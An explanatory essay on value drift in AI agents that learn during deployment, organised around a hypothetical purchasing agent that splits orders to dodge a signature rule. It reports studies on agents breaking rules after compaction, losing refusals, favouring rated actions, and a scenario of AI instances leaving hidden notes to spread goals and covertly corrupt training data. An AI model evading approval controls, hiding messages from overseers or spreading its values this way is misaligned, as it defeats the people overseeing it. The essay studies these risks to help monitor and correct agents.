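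Scripts need more care than notes. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 60% to 73% of the agents' memory files recorded the outdated field or value, compared with 92% of the notes that came with a saved script. *Always-On Agents* says that most skill libraries don't retest a stored procedure before running it. It also cites evidence that skills often work less well outside the role in which an agent learned them. The firm could archive the purchasing agent's script, have a fresh copy of the agent write a new one from the current forms and policy, and compare the two. The comparison would show which steps the old agent had added or dropped, including the third quote.

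A habit of checking results may also be worth carrying over, even if a person has to write the example that teaches it. Xu and colleagues replaced some agents' first task with a history the researchers had written, in which the agent made a correct request and then checked the stored result. When the service changed, these agents succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that had done the first task themselves. Agents given a written history without the checking step succeeded only 58% of the time. The agents copied the procedure they saw, so the example mattered more than who had produced it. The pump maker could start each new copy with a record of one properly handled order, including three quotes, a manager's signature, and a final check that the quantity and price are right.

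## How far agents' values move during use

A copy that starts with a record of one properly handled order may still be splitting orders six months later. How the firm should fix this depends on what has changed. If a compaction dropped the $10,000 rule, restoring it is enough. If the agent is applying a lesson from one kind of purchase to another, someone has to find the lesson and delete or narrow it. If months of notes have made the agent willing to do things it used to refuse, the cause may not be any single note. And if the agent now puts prompt delivery ahead of company policy, repeating the policy may only lead it to look for another way around it. Researchers have studied all four kinds of change, mostly in short simulations.

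### Instructions lost in compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in nine scenarios to find out what happens to an agent's rules when software summarises its context. Each scenario began with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100. The agent then did a long stretch of ordinary work before getting a request that broke the rule. A program checked the agent's last tool call for the forbidden action.

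No model broke a rule while the full context stayed in place. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Each model's rate comes from only 27 runs, but in a larger test on five of the models, the rate rose by an average of 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

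The agents still seemed willing to follow the rule, but it was missing from their summaries. Chen had three language models check 81 of the compacted sessions. The agents broke the rule 40% of the time when it had been lost, and never when it had survived. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when it worked from a summary without it, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary. The quality of the summary also mattered more than which agent read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's.

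Agents are most likely to drift from rules that are specific to one company. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms. Models refuse to disclose a customer's social security number even without an instruction, but they don't learn in training that a particular firm's limit is $100. The pump maker's $10,000 rule is just as arbitrary. It is also likely to go through many compactions in six months, and in Chen's tests, four consecutive compactions raised violations from zero to 78%.

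The effect of compaction depends on where the firm puts the rule. Compaction did no harm when the rule was in a system message that the software always preserved, but violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user's instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. Chen's remedy for those cases is to copy the rule word for word into the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, and agents still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. But it only works for rules that someone has put into words, which excludes an unspoken understanding at the pump maker that nobody drops an old supplier over a few dollars.

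The 30% figure comes from very short summaries, which Chen chose deliberately. When the summary could run to 300 words, the rule survived 88% of the time and violations fell to 7%. But the problem isn't confined to Chen's set-up. LangMem, a ready-made summarising tool, produced violations in 95% of 20 runs with DeepSeek and 70% with GLM-5.1.

### Preferences applied to the wrong task

An agent can also remember something correctly and use it where it doesn't belong. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* with MemDrift, a set of 105 invented scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. In one, the agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels. The user then asks it to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check of the data. The user's reading habits are not a reason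 to choose the quick check.

Each scenario has several settings that matter for safety, security or performance. The researchers measured the share of these settings that moved in the worse direction, compared with the same agent without memories. The share was 0.38 to 0.83, depending on the model, when the memories suggested impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk, and 0.05 to 0.12 when equally long memories suggested none of these. All eight models showed the effect, and it persisted with three common memory systems. These systems often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference, so a remark about novels became a general preference for speed.

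Dabas and colleagues call MemDrift a worst-case test. A language model rewrote each scenario up to four times to make GPT-5.2 go wrong as badly as possible, and the memories often shared words with the settings. When the researchers gave each scenario memories written for a different one, with no shared words, the effect was still 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% as large for GPT-5.4. The results therefore show that models are susceptible, but they don't measure how often ordinary memories cause errors. A scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as having the vulnerable kind of setting, and the researchers could cause the error in 42 of a sample of 50 flagged tools.

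To investigate why a remark about novels would affect a database, the researchers looked at the internal activity of one open model, Llama 3.3. They first recorded how this activity differed between explicit instructions to hurry and to take care, and did the same for the other traits. The biased memories pushed the activity in the same directions as the instructions. When the researchers pushed it back, the model chose the right setting in 49 of 66 cases that had gone wrong. The model seems to treat a fact about the user as an instruction about the work.

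The agent gives speed more weight than anyone asked it to, which comes close to value drift, but its values didn't change during the experiment. The memories were there from the start, and each test was a single request. The biased memories are also easy to remove if someone can tell which memories are relevant. A filter removed all of them from MemDrift, where the personal and professional matters have little in common. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. The purchasing agent's memories would be more like the harder cases, because a preference for fast delivery of gaskets has some relevance to buying steel plate.

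### Weaker refusals

Shao and colleagues found that useful experience could make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. They gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of practice on software problems, during which it summarised its attempts as strategies for later use. Before the practice, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful programs, and 0.6% succeeded. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor produced what the request asked for.

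The model's weights did not change. Perhaps pages of advice on solving coding problems lead a model to treat every request as another problem to solve. The experiment can't confirm this because it compared an agent with strategies in memory to one with no memory, so any long text about code might have caused some of the fall in refusals. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

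Refusals can fall even when neither the model nor its notes have changed. In another experiment, software spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of a coding system. The final workflow has the model write three answers and picks the best. The system's refusal rate on harmful requests dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step favors detailed answers and refusals contain little detail. If the three attempts were independent and the step always picked an answer over a refusal, the rate would fall to 0.363³, or 4.8%. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking step can remove most refusals even if the model is just as likely to refuse on each attempt.

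Changes to the weights come closer to a lasting change in values. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding tasks. Safety scores fell for every model, even though the invented tasks contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models tracked over 200 training steps. Safety training afterwards raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%. A separate agent that had practised using a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites and carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused. These models practised on tasks they had set themselves, though, rather than on work for customers.

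### What the job rewards

None of those agents was rewarded for being unsafe. An agent at work may be, because the feedback it learns from depends on what customers and managers notice. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but they can't remove such tasks from the work that customers bring. If breaking a rule gets a better response than following it, the agent learns to break it, although nobody wanted it to and perhaps nobody noticed.

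Human jobs can have the same effect. Besides people who bill by the hour, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions people in sales or negotiation, who often get better at manipulating others, and people whose pay depends on attention, who may come to produce what grabs attention instead of what is true. The post also describes a risk of side effects. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, so an agent whose weights learned to split orders might also become less honest about other things. Tasks that last for weeks could make this worse by rewarding agents that plan around outcomes and treat rules as obstacles.

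Shao and colleagues tested the basic mechanism with 40 invented work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed an agent's past actions and the ratings they had earned. The agent then got a new case where repeating the highly rated action would harm the user or the business. The models took the harmful action in an average of 71.8% of cases when they had a history, and never without one. In one history, patients had rated a medical agent highly for being reassuring. When the next user had been shot, the agent offered comfort and suggested deep breathing.

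The researchers wrote these histories so that the ratings rewarded the wrong behaviour, which makes the 71.8% another worst case. They also ran a customer-service agent through 100 simulated rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the timing is approximate. But if one event can cause such a shift, the purchasing agent's change may date from the afternoon in March when a split order arrived early and somebody thanked the agent.

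The agent in this simulation may have come to want high ratings for their own sake, or it may just believe that a good rating means it has helped the customer. The firm would lose the same money either way, but correcting a false belief should be easier than changing an aim.

### Goals under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested changes of aim more directly in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (AIES 2025). They had each agent run a simulated investment fund with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Their main measure of drift is how far the share of the budget invested in line with the goal falls under pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

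In one experiment, agents traded for 30 quarters with either a profit goal or an emissions goal. They received emails from investors and staff, along with news about rival funds, that favored the other goal but never ordered a change. Agents with the profit goal ended with scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored 0.25 to 0.37. A firmer prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything except its goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

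In a harder experiment, the firmer prompt wasn't enough to prevent drift. The agents had to pursue profits to build up the fund, then return to cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profits, the less fully most of them returned. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought. But after 64 quarters on profits, with investors still arguing for profits, it failed to sell many of the polluting stocks it already owned and scored 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction.

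The researchers then looked for the cause:

- They replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so distance from the original instructions can't explain most of it.
- They kept the portfolio but emptied the agent's context before it had to switch back. Drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase, so the trend didn't come from having a complicated portfolio to sort out.
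- They replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings. The more of these it had in its context, the worse it did at its actual task.

The most likely explanation is that the agents copied the pattern of their own earlier actions, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant. This makes the drift look more like a habit than a new aim. A purchasing agent with 30 split orders in its context may split the next one because it split the previous 30. However, some agents' descriptions of their goals changed as well. When the researchers asked each agent at the end of a run what goal it was following, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always gave the original goal, while GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong goal or a mixture of the original and wrong goals. GPT-4o mini may have taken on a new goal, or it may have been describing the pattern in its context.

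Arike and colleagues gave the models all their goals in prompts, so the experiments didn't test values acquired in training, which are mostly what safety tests before release examine. They used four models from 2024 and advise against using the same test on stronger models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between instructions and trained values in GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each run consisted of 12 coding requests under a standing instruction to favour one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In some runs, the code included comments in favour of the opposite value. They also tested every instruction in reverse and repeated each experiment ten times.

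The agents mostly moved towards security and privacy. When GPT-5 mini had an instruction to skip a security check for speed and saw comments against doing so, it disobeyed increasingly often, and every time by the ninth request. With the instruction and comments reversed, it showed little drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke an instruction without pressure, but did so in response to comments in favour of privacy or security. Grok Code Fast 1, the exception, sometimes gave up privacy in response to comments that the data would be more useful without it, and told the user that it was doing so.

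Most of this is drift away from the operator's instruction and back towards what the developer trained into the model, which a safety tester might approve of. Some of the "violations" look like good judgment, since a worried comment from a security reviewer is a fair reason for a programmer to hesitate. New comments appeared before each request, so the rise over a run combines the effects of time and growing pressure. Saebo and colleagues list other limits, including small codebases and somewhat contrived choices between two options.

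The direction of this drift is only partly reassuring for the pump maker. Its agent might gradually stop following an instruction to send suppliers' bank details in unprotected emails, which would be good. But the experiments don't cover rules with no strong value behind them, like the one requiring three quotes, and Chen's results suggest that little besides the instruction itself would keep a model following such a rule.

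### Simpler values through reflection

An agent's aims might also change because it thinks about them. The post on safety and alignment describes value systematization, AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to see several of its values as special cases of one simpler, broader value. Ngo's main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. Much of the simpler value's appeal is that it also gives clear answers where the intuitions didn't.

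The simpler value agrees with the old ones in familiar cases and can depart from them in unusual ones. Some departures are welcome, such as extending moral concern to animals. Others are atrocious, such as deciding to end all suffering by killing everyone. For the purchasing agent, the process might go like this:

1. The agent has rules about quotes, signatures and project codes, and it also wants parts to arrive on time.
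2. In March, an urgent steel order needs a signature and the manager is away. Two of its values now conflict, so it considers what the signature is for.
3. It concludes that all the rules exist to stop the firm from wasting money.
4. It saves this conclusion as a note, and from then on it treats the rules as advice about avoiding waste.
5. A $14,000 order at a good price wastes nothing, so the signature seems pointless, and the agent splits the order.

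No step here is stupid, and a manager who read the note might agree with it. But requiring a signature also lets a person spot fraud or say that the firm no longer needs the steel. The agent's principle leaves out those purposes. The agent would still handle most orders exactly as before, so a test on ordinary orders wouldn't reveal the change.

According to the post, several researchers doubt that an agent would question its goals like this, because it can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers could train agents not to question their instructions. The post replies that planning already involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. It concedes that the habit may not extend to the agent's highest goals, but lists four things that could extend it. For example, goals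 can conflict, as in step 2. Developers may also ask for reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, where it hopes Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them. An agent may also face situations in which people's wishes are unclear, so that it has to work out what they would want.

The fourth is a change in how the agent understands the world. Parfit's view of personal identity, for example, led him to argue that it makes no sense to care greatly about your own future welfare and not at all about other people's. An AI that valued conscious experience might come to believe that consciousness doesn't exist, and then have to decide what to value instead. It might carry on much as before, or it might conclude that nothing matters.

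An agent with a memory store can keep such conclusions and may pass them to other instances that share the store. This is still argument and analogy, since none of the experiments above shows an agent replacing several values with a simpler one. Saebo's agents did face conflicting values, but they may simply have followed the stronger of the two.

### How much of this is value drift

The best evidence for value drift in the strict sense is the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found. The evidence is strongest for the models that trained themselves, because their refusals declined gradually and later training barely reversed the decline. The investment agents' aims also changed in some sense, but clearing their context removed the trend. The lost rules aren't value drift, and the misapplied preferences and the coding agents' return to trained values are doubtful cases. A firm that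 finds its agent breaking a rule should therefore first suspect a lost instruction or a bad memory.

The experiments were also very short compared with six months of work.

| Experiment | Length of one run |
|---|---|
| Dabas and colleagues, misapplied preferences | One request |
| Chen, lost rules | One session, with up to four compactions |
| Saebo and colleagues, conflicting values | 12 coding requests |
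| Shao and colleagues, coding agent's refusals | Three rounds of practice |
| Shao and colleagues, refunds | 100 simulated rounds |
| Arike and colleagues, investment goals | Up to 74 trading quarters, or about 100,000 tokens |

Measured in tokens, the investment runs were the longest of these experiments. They covered 74 quarters, more than 18 years of a fund's life, in 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that several months of work might fit in 40 million tokens, 400 times as many. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of real use. Security research has a similar gap. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

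*Agent Drift* simulated 847 workflows covering the equivalent of 3 to 18 months, including the passage of time and the labels for correct answers. It reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that drifting systems succeeded at 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The rate of drift depends on what the simulation assumes about how agents change, so measurements of working agents would have to confirm those assumptions before the rate could be applied to real use.

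The paper's stability index compares an agent's later behaviour with its first 20 interactions, using measures such as reply length and the order of tool use. A purchasing agent that learned to check the foundry's discount before asking for quotes would therefore score as less stable, although it had only got better at its job. The index also includes how often people have to step in, so the paper's finding that systems with low scores need people to step in three times as often is partly true by definition. This evidence doesn't justify the pump maker scheduling a reset every 73 interactions.

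## Whether a reset removes the drift

Even a well-timed reset removes the drift only if the operator wipes the part of the agent where the changed values are stored. The purchasing agent's habit of splitting orders could be stored in a note, a script, its weights or another agent's memory. The people and suppliers the agent deals with could also have picked up the habit.

### Where a changed value can survive

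Clearing the context doesn't remove the March note, the April script, or the files the agent works with. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen also counts shared codebases and Slack workspaces as long-term memory, because later instances read what earlier ones left there.

The firm's order history can have the same effect. An agent that opens it in a new session will see 30 pairs of orders just under $10,000, all in its own name. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* warns that models readily continue behaviour from earlier in a conversation, especially if it appears to be their own. It also reports preliminary signs that frontier models sometimes continue misaligned work already under way. An order history isn't a conversation, so its influence may be weaker.

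Rolling the memory store back to February would remove the March note. But a session open during the rollback would still have the note in its context and might save it again. The travel agent may also have a copy in its own store. A process like Anthropic's "dreaming" might derive the same lesson again from the March records, unless the operator removes those too.

If the drift is in the weights, loading the file saved before the change removes it, but retraining the model to behave well may not. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that a model whose behaviour has returned to normal may still retain effects of the earlier training that make it easy to relapse. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three remedies for models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow fault. The remedies reduced or removed the misbehaviour on existing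 tests, but the models could still misbehave when the context contained particular triggers. For example, a retrained purchasing agent might get every required signature during testing, then split orders to avoid needing approval whenever an email mentions that the manager is away.

Restoring the old file avoids this problem, but the developer can still bring the habit back by training the restored model on the same logs or leaving the old notes attached.

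A fresh copy with an empty store has none of the old copy's records, but it starts work in a firm that the old copy has changed. By August, the steel supplier sends two quotes for every large order because the agent always asked for two. A clerk in the workshop has learned to split big requests in half, and tells the new copy that this is how the firm does it. A commenter on Mallen's post wonders whether people could act as a memory bank between prompts, and the clerk does so unintentionally. To remove the drift, the pump maker would have to correct the clerk and the supplier as well as the agent.

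### Spread through shared memory

The clerk passes on the habit by accident. Mallen is more concerned about agents that pass on their values deliberately. In his example, an AI dislikes something about how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory bank that people can't read, to make later instances care more about AI welfare. These notes could eventually give the instances a long-term aim strong enough that they try to take control of the lab, for example by secretly corrupting the data used to train future models. Mallen adds that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

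He argues that values concerned with long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because an agent that wants to change how the lab is run in two years needs later instances to continue the work. His 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls such goals "sticky", because spreading one adds to the labour available for pursuing it. Over many sessions, a shared store could therefore collect more of these values than of harmless ones, even if few instances held them at first.

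Suppose one session in a thousand writes such a note, and every later session that reads the store acts on it. Over a thousand sessions, about 370 would act on a note, on average, or about 24 if the operator empties the store every 50 sessions. The reset limits how many sessions read a note, but it doesn't make a session less likely to write one. The calculation assumes that nothing survives outside the store.

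In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) induced misaligned goals and found that these could pass to a fresh agent through stored notes. Auditing or removing memory reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. In 2025, Mallen called the risk of such transfer speculative and said that nobody had seen a clear example. His follow-up describes it as the most plausible way for current AIs to become consistently adversarial, but still quite unlikely. The Alignment Forum page for *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* also includes a prediction that selection among text memories will be weaker and more benign than selection during reinforcement learning.

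Mallen proposes five countermeasures:

- Ask the AI for help. It wasn't badly misaligned at the start, and the operator can nearly always restore that state. It could help to build test stores with bad notes planted in them, or inspect the real store. But an instance that agrees with what it reads there may not report it, so operators should also look at statistics such as how often agents refer to a particular note.
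- Repeat the alignment tests during deployment. This takes a lot of work, and the testers may be busy with the next model.
- Carry less state between tasks, by keeping several separate stores, running some instances without memory, limiting context, or periodically deleting memory and restoring earlier weights.
- Monitor the agent with a copy that doesn't share its memories. The copy may miss bad actions because it lacks the agent's context, and running it costs extra.
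- Keep memories in a form that people can read. This may put a developer at a disadvantage, and agents might still hide messages in innocent-looking text.

Mallen thinks the AI's help, repeated tests and a monitor without memory could remove much of the risk with little loss of ability. He doesn't say the same of resets, presumably because they discard useful experience. For the purchasing agent, the monitor looks like the best trade-off, since a copy without the March note would probably object to split orders.

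### Recurrence after a reset

The purchasing agent probably started splitting orders because the job rewards prompt delivery and nobody checks for signatures. A reset doesn't change either condition, so if the pump maker resets the agent every month, each copy has a month to learn the habit again.

Suppose the agent splits one order in its first month, two in its second and so on. Without a reset, it splits 21 orders in six months. With a monthly reset, it splits one every month, or six in total. This improvement depends on the habit growing steadily. If the agent learns to split orders after one slow signature in the first week, monthly resets give the firm only about one week in four free of the habit. If the habit takes three months to form, monthly resets prevent it.

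It is often hard to know whether drift comes from accumulated memories or from a chance event. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated got worse around round 60, soon after it was praised for an unreasonable refund. If dozens of earlier memories had made the agent more generous, a reset at round 50 might have prevented that refund. If the agent granted it by chance, it could grant another in any round, and regular resets would only limit how long the effects lasted.

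The firm would do better to remove the reason for splitting orders. If a deputy could sign whenever the manager was away, a split order would arrive no sooner than a whole one. A single reset after that change might be enough, but a reset before it would leave the new copy waiting for the same slow signatures. Regular resets can make the cause harder to notice, because each month's lapse looks small and new. Six fresh copies that all start splitting orders are good evidence that the job causes the splitting, but somebody has to compare the months to see the pattern.

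Some firms will want to clean the memory store every month instead of emptying it. A November 2025 post from Redwood Research proposes an "alignment drift hypothesis", which holds that enough successive changes will leave an AI misaligned even if developers select each change using fixed but unreliable tests. The post doesn't claim that this always happens. Suppose the purchasing agent writes ten bad notes a month, including two of kinds that the firm's check always misses. After six months of cleaning, the store holds 12 bad notes. If the check instead missed a random fifth of the bad notes each time, it would catch most of the leftovers a month later, and the number remaining after each cleaning would level off at two or three. Emptying the store removes all the bad notes, including those the check would never catch.

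### Periodic resets during training

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, tested periodic resets under a reward that stayed the same throughout. They reset a model's weights during training, not an agent at work, and by "drift" they mean lost fluency or ability, which often accompanies a rising reward. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep a running average of the model's weights, starting from the original weights θ₀. After every update, the new average is (1 − η) × the current weights + η × the old average, with η at 0.99 or 0.995.
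2. Every *n* updates, replace the model's weights with the average.
3. Set the average back to θ₀ and continue training.

Only the average, not the model itself, goes all the way back to θ₀. The method also keeps the value function, which predicts how much reward the model will earn, so that training can recover quickly after a reset.

In one test, the researchers trained two translation models together, one from French to English and the other from English to German. The training data contained only French and German, so nothing in it kept the intermediate English accurate. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 33.2 for the German but only 29.6 for the English (higher is better). With two resets, the scores were 32.9 and 36.3, and the English matched that of a translator they had left unchanged. After the first reset, the German score dipped and recovered within 5,000 updates, but the English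 didn't fall back to its earlier low. The second reset had a smaller effect because the average had also drifted slightly by then.

The researchers also trained LLaMA-7B, an open model, to answer technical questions. Standard training, which already included a KL penalty, reduced the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. With resets, the share stayed at 11.0%, and the reward rose slightly more than with standard training. The benefit was much smaller when GPT-2, an older model, learned to write positive film reviews. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 32.45 to 33.45 with standard training and to 33.32 with resets. Resets prevented only about an eighth of the drift, though the model trained with them received a slightly higher reward.

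Elastic Reset is designed to earn the same reward with less damage, which makes sense if the reward is roughly right, but the purchasing agent's problem is the reward itself. A method that preserved the agent's ability to predict what earns praise would probably help it learn order-splitting again. Noukhovitch and colleagues also chose the reset interval based on when the model seemed to be overfitting, so their results don't show how often a firm should reset a working agent.

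Later researchers have used a different kind of reset, in which the model keeps its weights but the reference for the KL penalty changes. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run in which scores on programming-contest problems suddenly fell. The researchers restored stability by refreshing the reference model and the optimiser's stored state. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) made the current model the new reference at fixed intervals.

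Resetting the reference model gave mixed results. When Pythia 1B, a small model, learned to summarise Reddit posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference model. But the larger of two Qwen models did about equally well either way. On a set of general instructions, the fixed reference model did better for two of three model sizes. Gradient regularisation, which steers training towards solutions that still work after small changes to the weights, beat both methods at all three sizes.

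Moving the reference may improve training, but it has the opposite effect to a safety reset. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

p₀(*y*) × exp(r(*y*) / β)

where p₀ is the reference model's probability and r is the reward. If that model becomes the next reference and the reward stays the same, the exponents add up. After *i* rounds, the result is the same as one round with a penalty of β/*i*, as Ackermann and colleagues point out. Six rounds would therefore leave the pull towards the tested model at a sixth of its original strength. A developer who says that a model had regular "resets" during training may mean that it moved further from its starting point, not that it returned there.

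### Corrections that a reset discards

A working agent can also become safer than its tested checkpoint, and a reset removes that improvement too. Suppose that in February somebody posing as the foundry emailed the purchasing agent new bank details. The agent was about to pay when a clerk in accounts told it to always phone the supplier first, and it has done so since. A reset in July would erase that habit and leave the agent as easy to fool as it was in February.

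Repeated resets may also wear out the people who correct the agent. A manager who has explained the signature rule to five copies may not explain it to the sixth. The firm would then have the risks of a new agent every month, with less supervision than new staff usually get.

Whether a reset makes the agent safer overall depends on how much it has drifted and how much it has learned from being corrected. After six months, the purchasing agent is worse than its checkpoint at getting signatures and better at spotting fraud. Before resetting it, the firm could add the clerk's advice to the standing instructions for every new copy. But this works only for corrections that somebody remembers. The agent may have learned from several small complaints to double-check one broker's invoices. If the only record is a line among hundreds of supplier notes, the firm may delete it without knowing that it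 mattered.

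## When drift justifies a reset

Since January, the purchasing agent has started double-checking one broker's invoices, phoning suppliers before changing their bank details, and splitting large orders. Before deciding whether to reset the agent, the pump maker has to decide what to compare it with. Counting every change as drift would lead the company to reset an agent that has got better at spotting fraud, but it would never reset the agent if it treated every change as learning.

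### Drift or learning

The firm could judge drift against the tested checkpoint, a written charter kept outside the agent's memory, or whatever its managers want today. These standards often conflict.

| The agent's behaviour in August | Tested checkpoint | Written charter | Managers' present wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits large orders to avoid signatures | Differs | Breaks it | Unwanted |
| Phones suppliers about new bank details | Differs | Not covered | Wanted |
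| Asks for only two quotes for gaskets | Differs | Breaks it | Wanted |
| Still buys from a supplier the firm fell out with in June | Matches | Not covered | Unwanted |

In the gasket case, the head of purchasing told the agent in June that two quotes are enough because only two companies make the part, but nobody updated the charter. The agent has drifted relative to its checkpoint and the charter, but it has learned what the managers want. A manager decided on the change, so it isn't drift in the strict sense. But software that compares the agent with its checkpoint would report the missing quote alongside the split orders, because the comparison doesn't show who decided on each change.

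Managers' wishes are more current than a January checkpoint, but managers disagree with each other. The workshop manager may welcome split orders because his steel arrives early, while the finance director who wrote the signature rule would object strongly. The agent can also change what managers want. After six months of prompt deliveries, they may all come to see signatures as a nuisance, and the agent's behavior would then match their wishes.

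An opinion piece in Mint, by a technology consultant and investor, argues for a charter that overrides the agent's memory when the two conflict. The firm would treat each conflict as an early warning. In the gasket case, the agent would request an unnecessary third quote until someone noticed that the charter was out of date, which is a minor mistake. The piece also describes an agent that always picks the cheapest vendor because someone once mentioned a budget. If the charter didn't cover price, the firm couldn't use it to decide whether that is drift.

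Knowing where a lesson came from helps in judging it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that real outcomes and users' corrections are stronger evidence of learning than an agent's own reflections, which it may store and later retrieve as if they were facts. The purchasing agent got its nine-day figure for gaskets from delivery records, and it phones suppliers because a clerk corrected it. Its note that managers would rather not see routine paperwork deserves a closer look than those two lessons, because the agent concluded this only from the fact that nobody had complained.

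The same applies to conclusions that an agent reaches by thinking about its own objectives. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this process reflective goal-formation. For example, an agent might conclude that the purchasing rules exist only to prevent waste. Even if its argument is sensible, nobody at the firm has approved that change. A manager who agrees with the argument can adopt the change by amending the charter.

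Lam and colleagues say that distinguishing drift from a legitimate update is an open problem. A filter that rejects whatever contradicts an agent's established memory would also stop it from learning a customer's new address. For now, the firm probably has to use all the standards together. It can compare the agent with the checkpoint to find changes, use the charter to judge most of them, and have an authorized person decide the rest and update the charter.

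### Testing the agent's work

The *Mint* piece also proposes holding back some of the agent's original tasks and grading it on them repeatedly. The pump maker could give its agent the same 20 large orders every month and count how many it splits. The company should test a copy that can't save anything, so the working agent doesn't remember the orders.

The agent could pass this test and still have drifted, because the test may not include whatever triggers the behaviour. For example, the agent might split 30% of large orders when the manager is away and none when she is in. If each test order had a 5% chance of mentioning that she is away, the 20 orders would reveal a split only about a quarter of the time. If all 20 mentioned her absence, the test would almost certainly reveal one, but somebody would have to suspect that her absence mattered to write such a test.

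Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a new layout on a supplier's website. The firm can check for this by giving the same orders to a reference instance, a fresh copy of the tested checkpoint. If both do badly, the orders have probably become harder. This comparison can't reveal a fault already in the checkpoint, since both copies have it. It can also raise false alarms when the copies differ only because the agent has learned something. For example, the experienced agent orders gaskets nine days ahead, while the reference instance orders them five days ahead. Giving the reference instance the agent's facts but not its habits would remove some of these false alarms, if someone can separate facts from habits.

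The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the state that evaluators examined. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger another evaluation. That seems better than an automatic reset, because the model could have moved that far through six months of useful learning.

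### Reviewing changes to memory

Instead of testing what the agent does, the firm could inspect what it writes down. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, built a tool that scores each edit to an agent's skill files for a particular trait, in their case a tendency to seek out sensitive data. It works as follows:

1. A text-embedding model turns the file before and after the edit into two long lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
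2. The tool subtracts the first list from the second and scales the result to a standard length, which leaves only the direction of the change.
3. A regression on edits that people have already rated learns which direction means "more data-seeking".
4. The tool scores each new edit by how far it points that way.

The tool correctly judged whether an edit made the skill more or less data-seeking in 91.2% of 68 cases. Simple keyword rules were right in 63.2%, while GPT-5.4, given the same edits and a plain question, was right in all of them. The tool's advantages are that it is fast and always gives the same edit the same score. Its few errors were on edits it scored close to zero. Most of the test was easy, however, because the researchers created those edits themselves to clearly increase or decrease the trait. In a trial on a working agent, the tool gave its highest score to an edit that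 added functions for logging in to remote servers and setting up virtual machines. That edit was worth checking, but it may have been a legitimate new skill.

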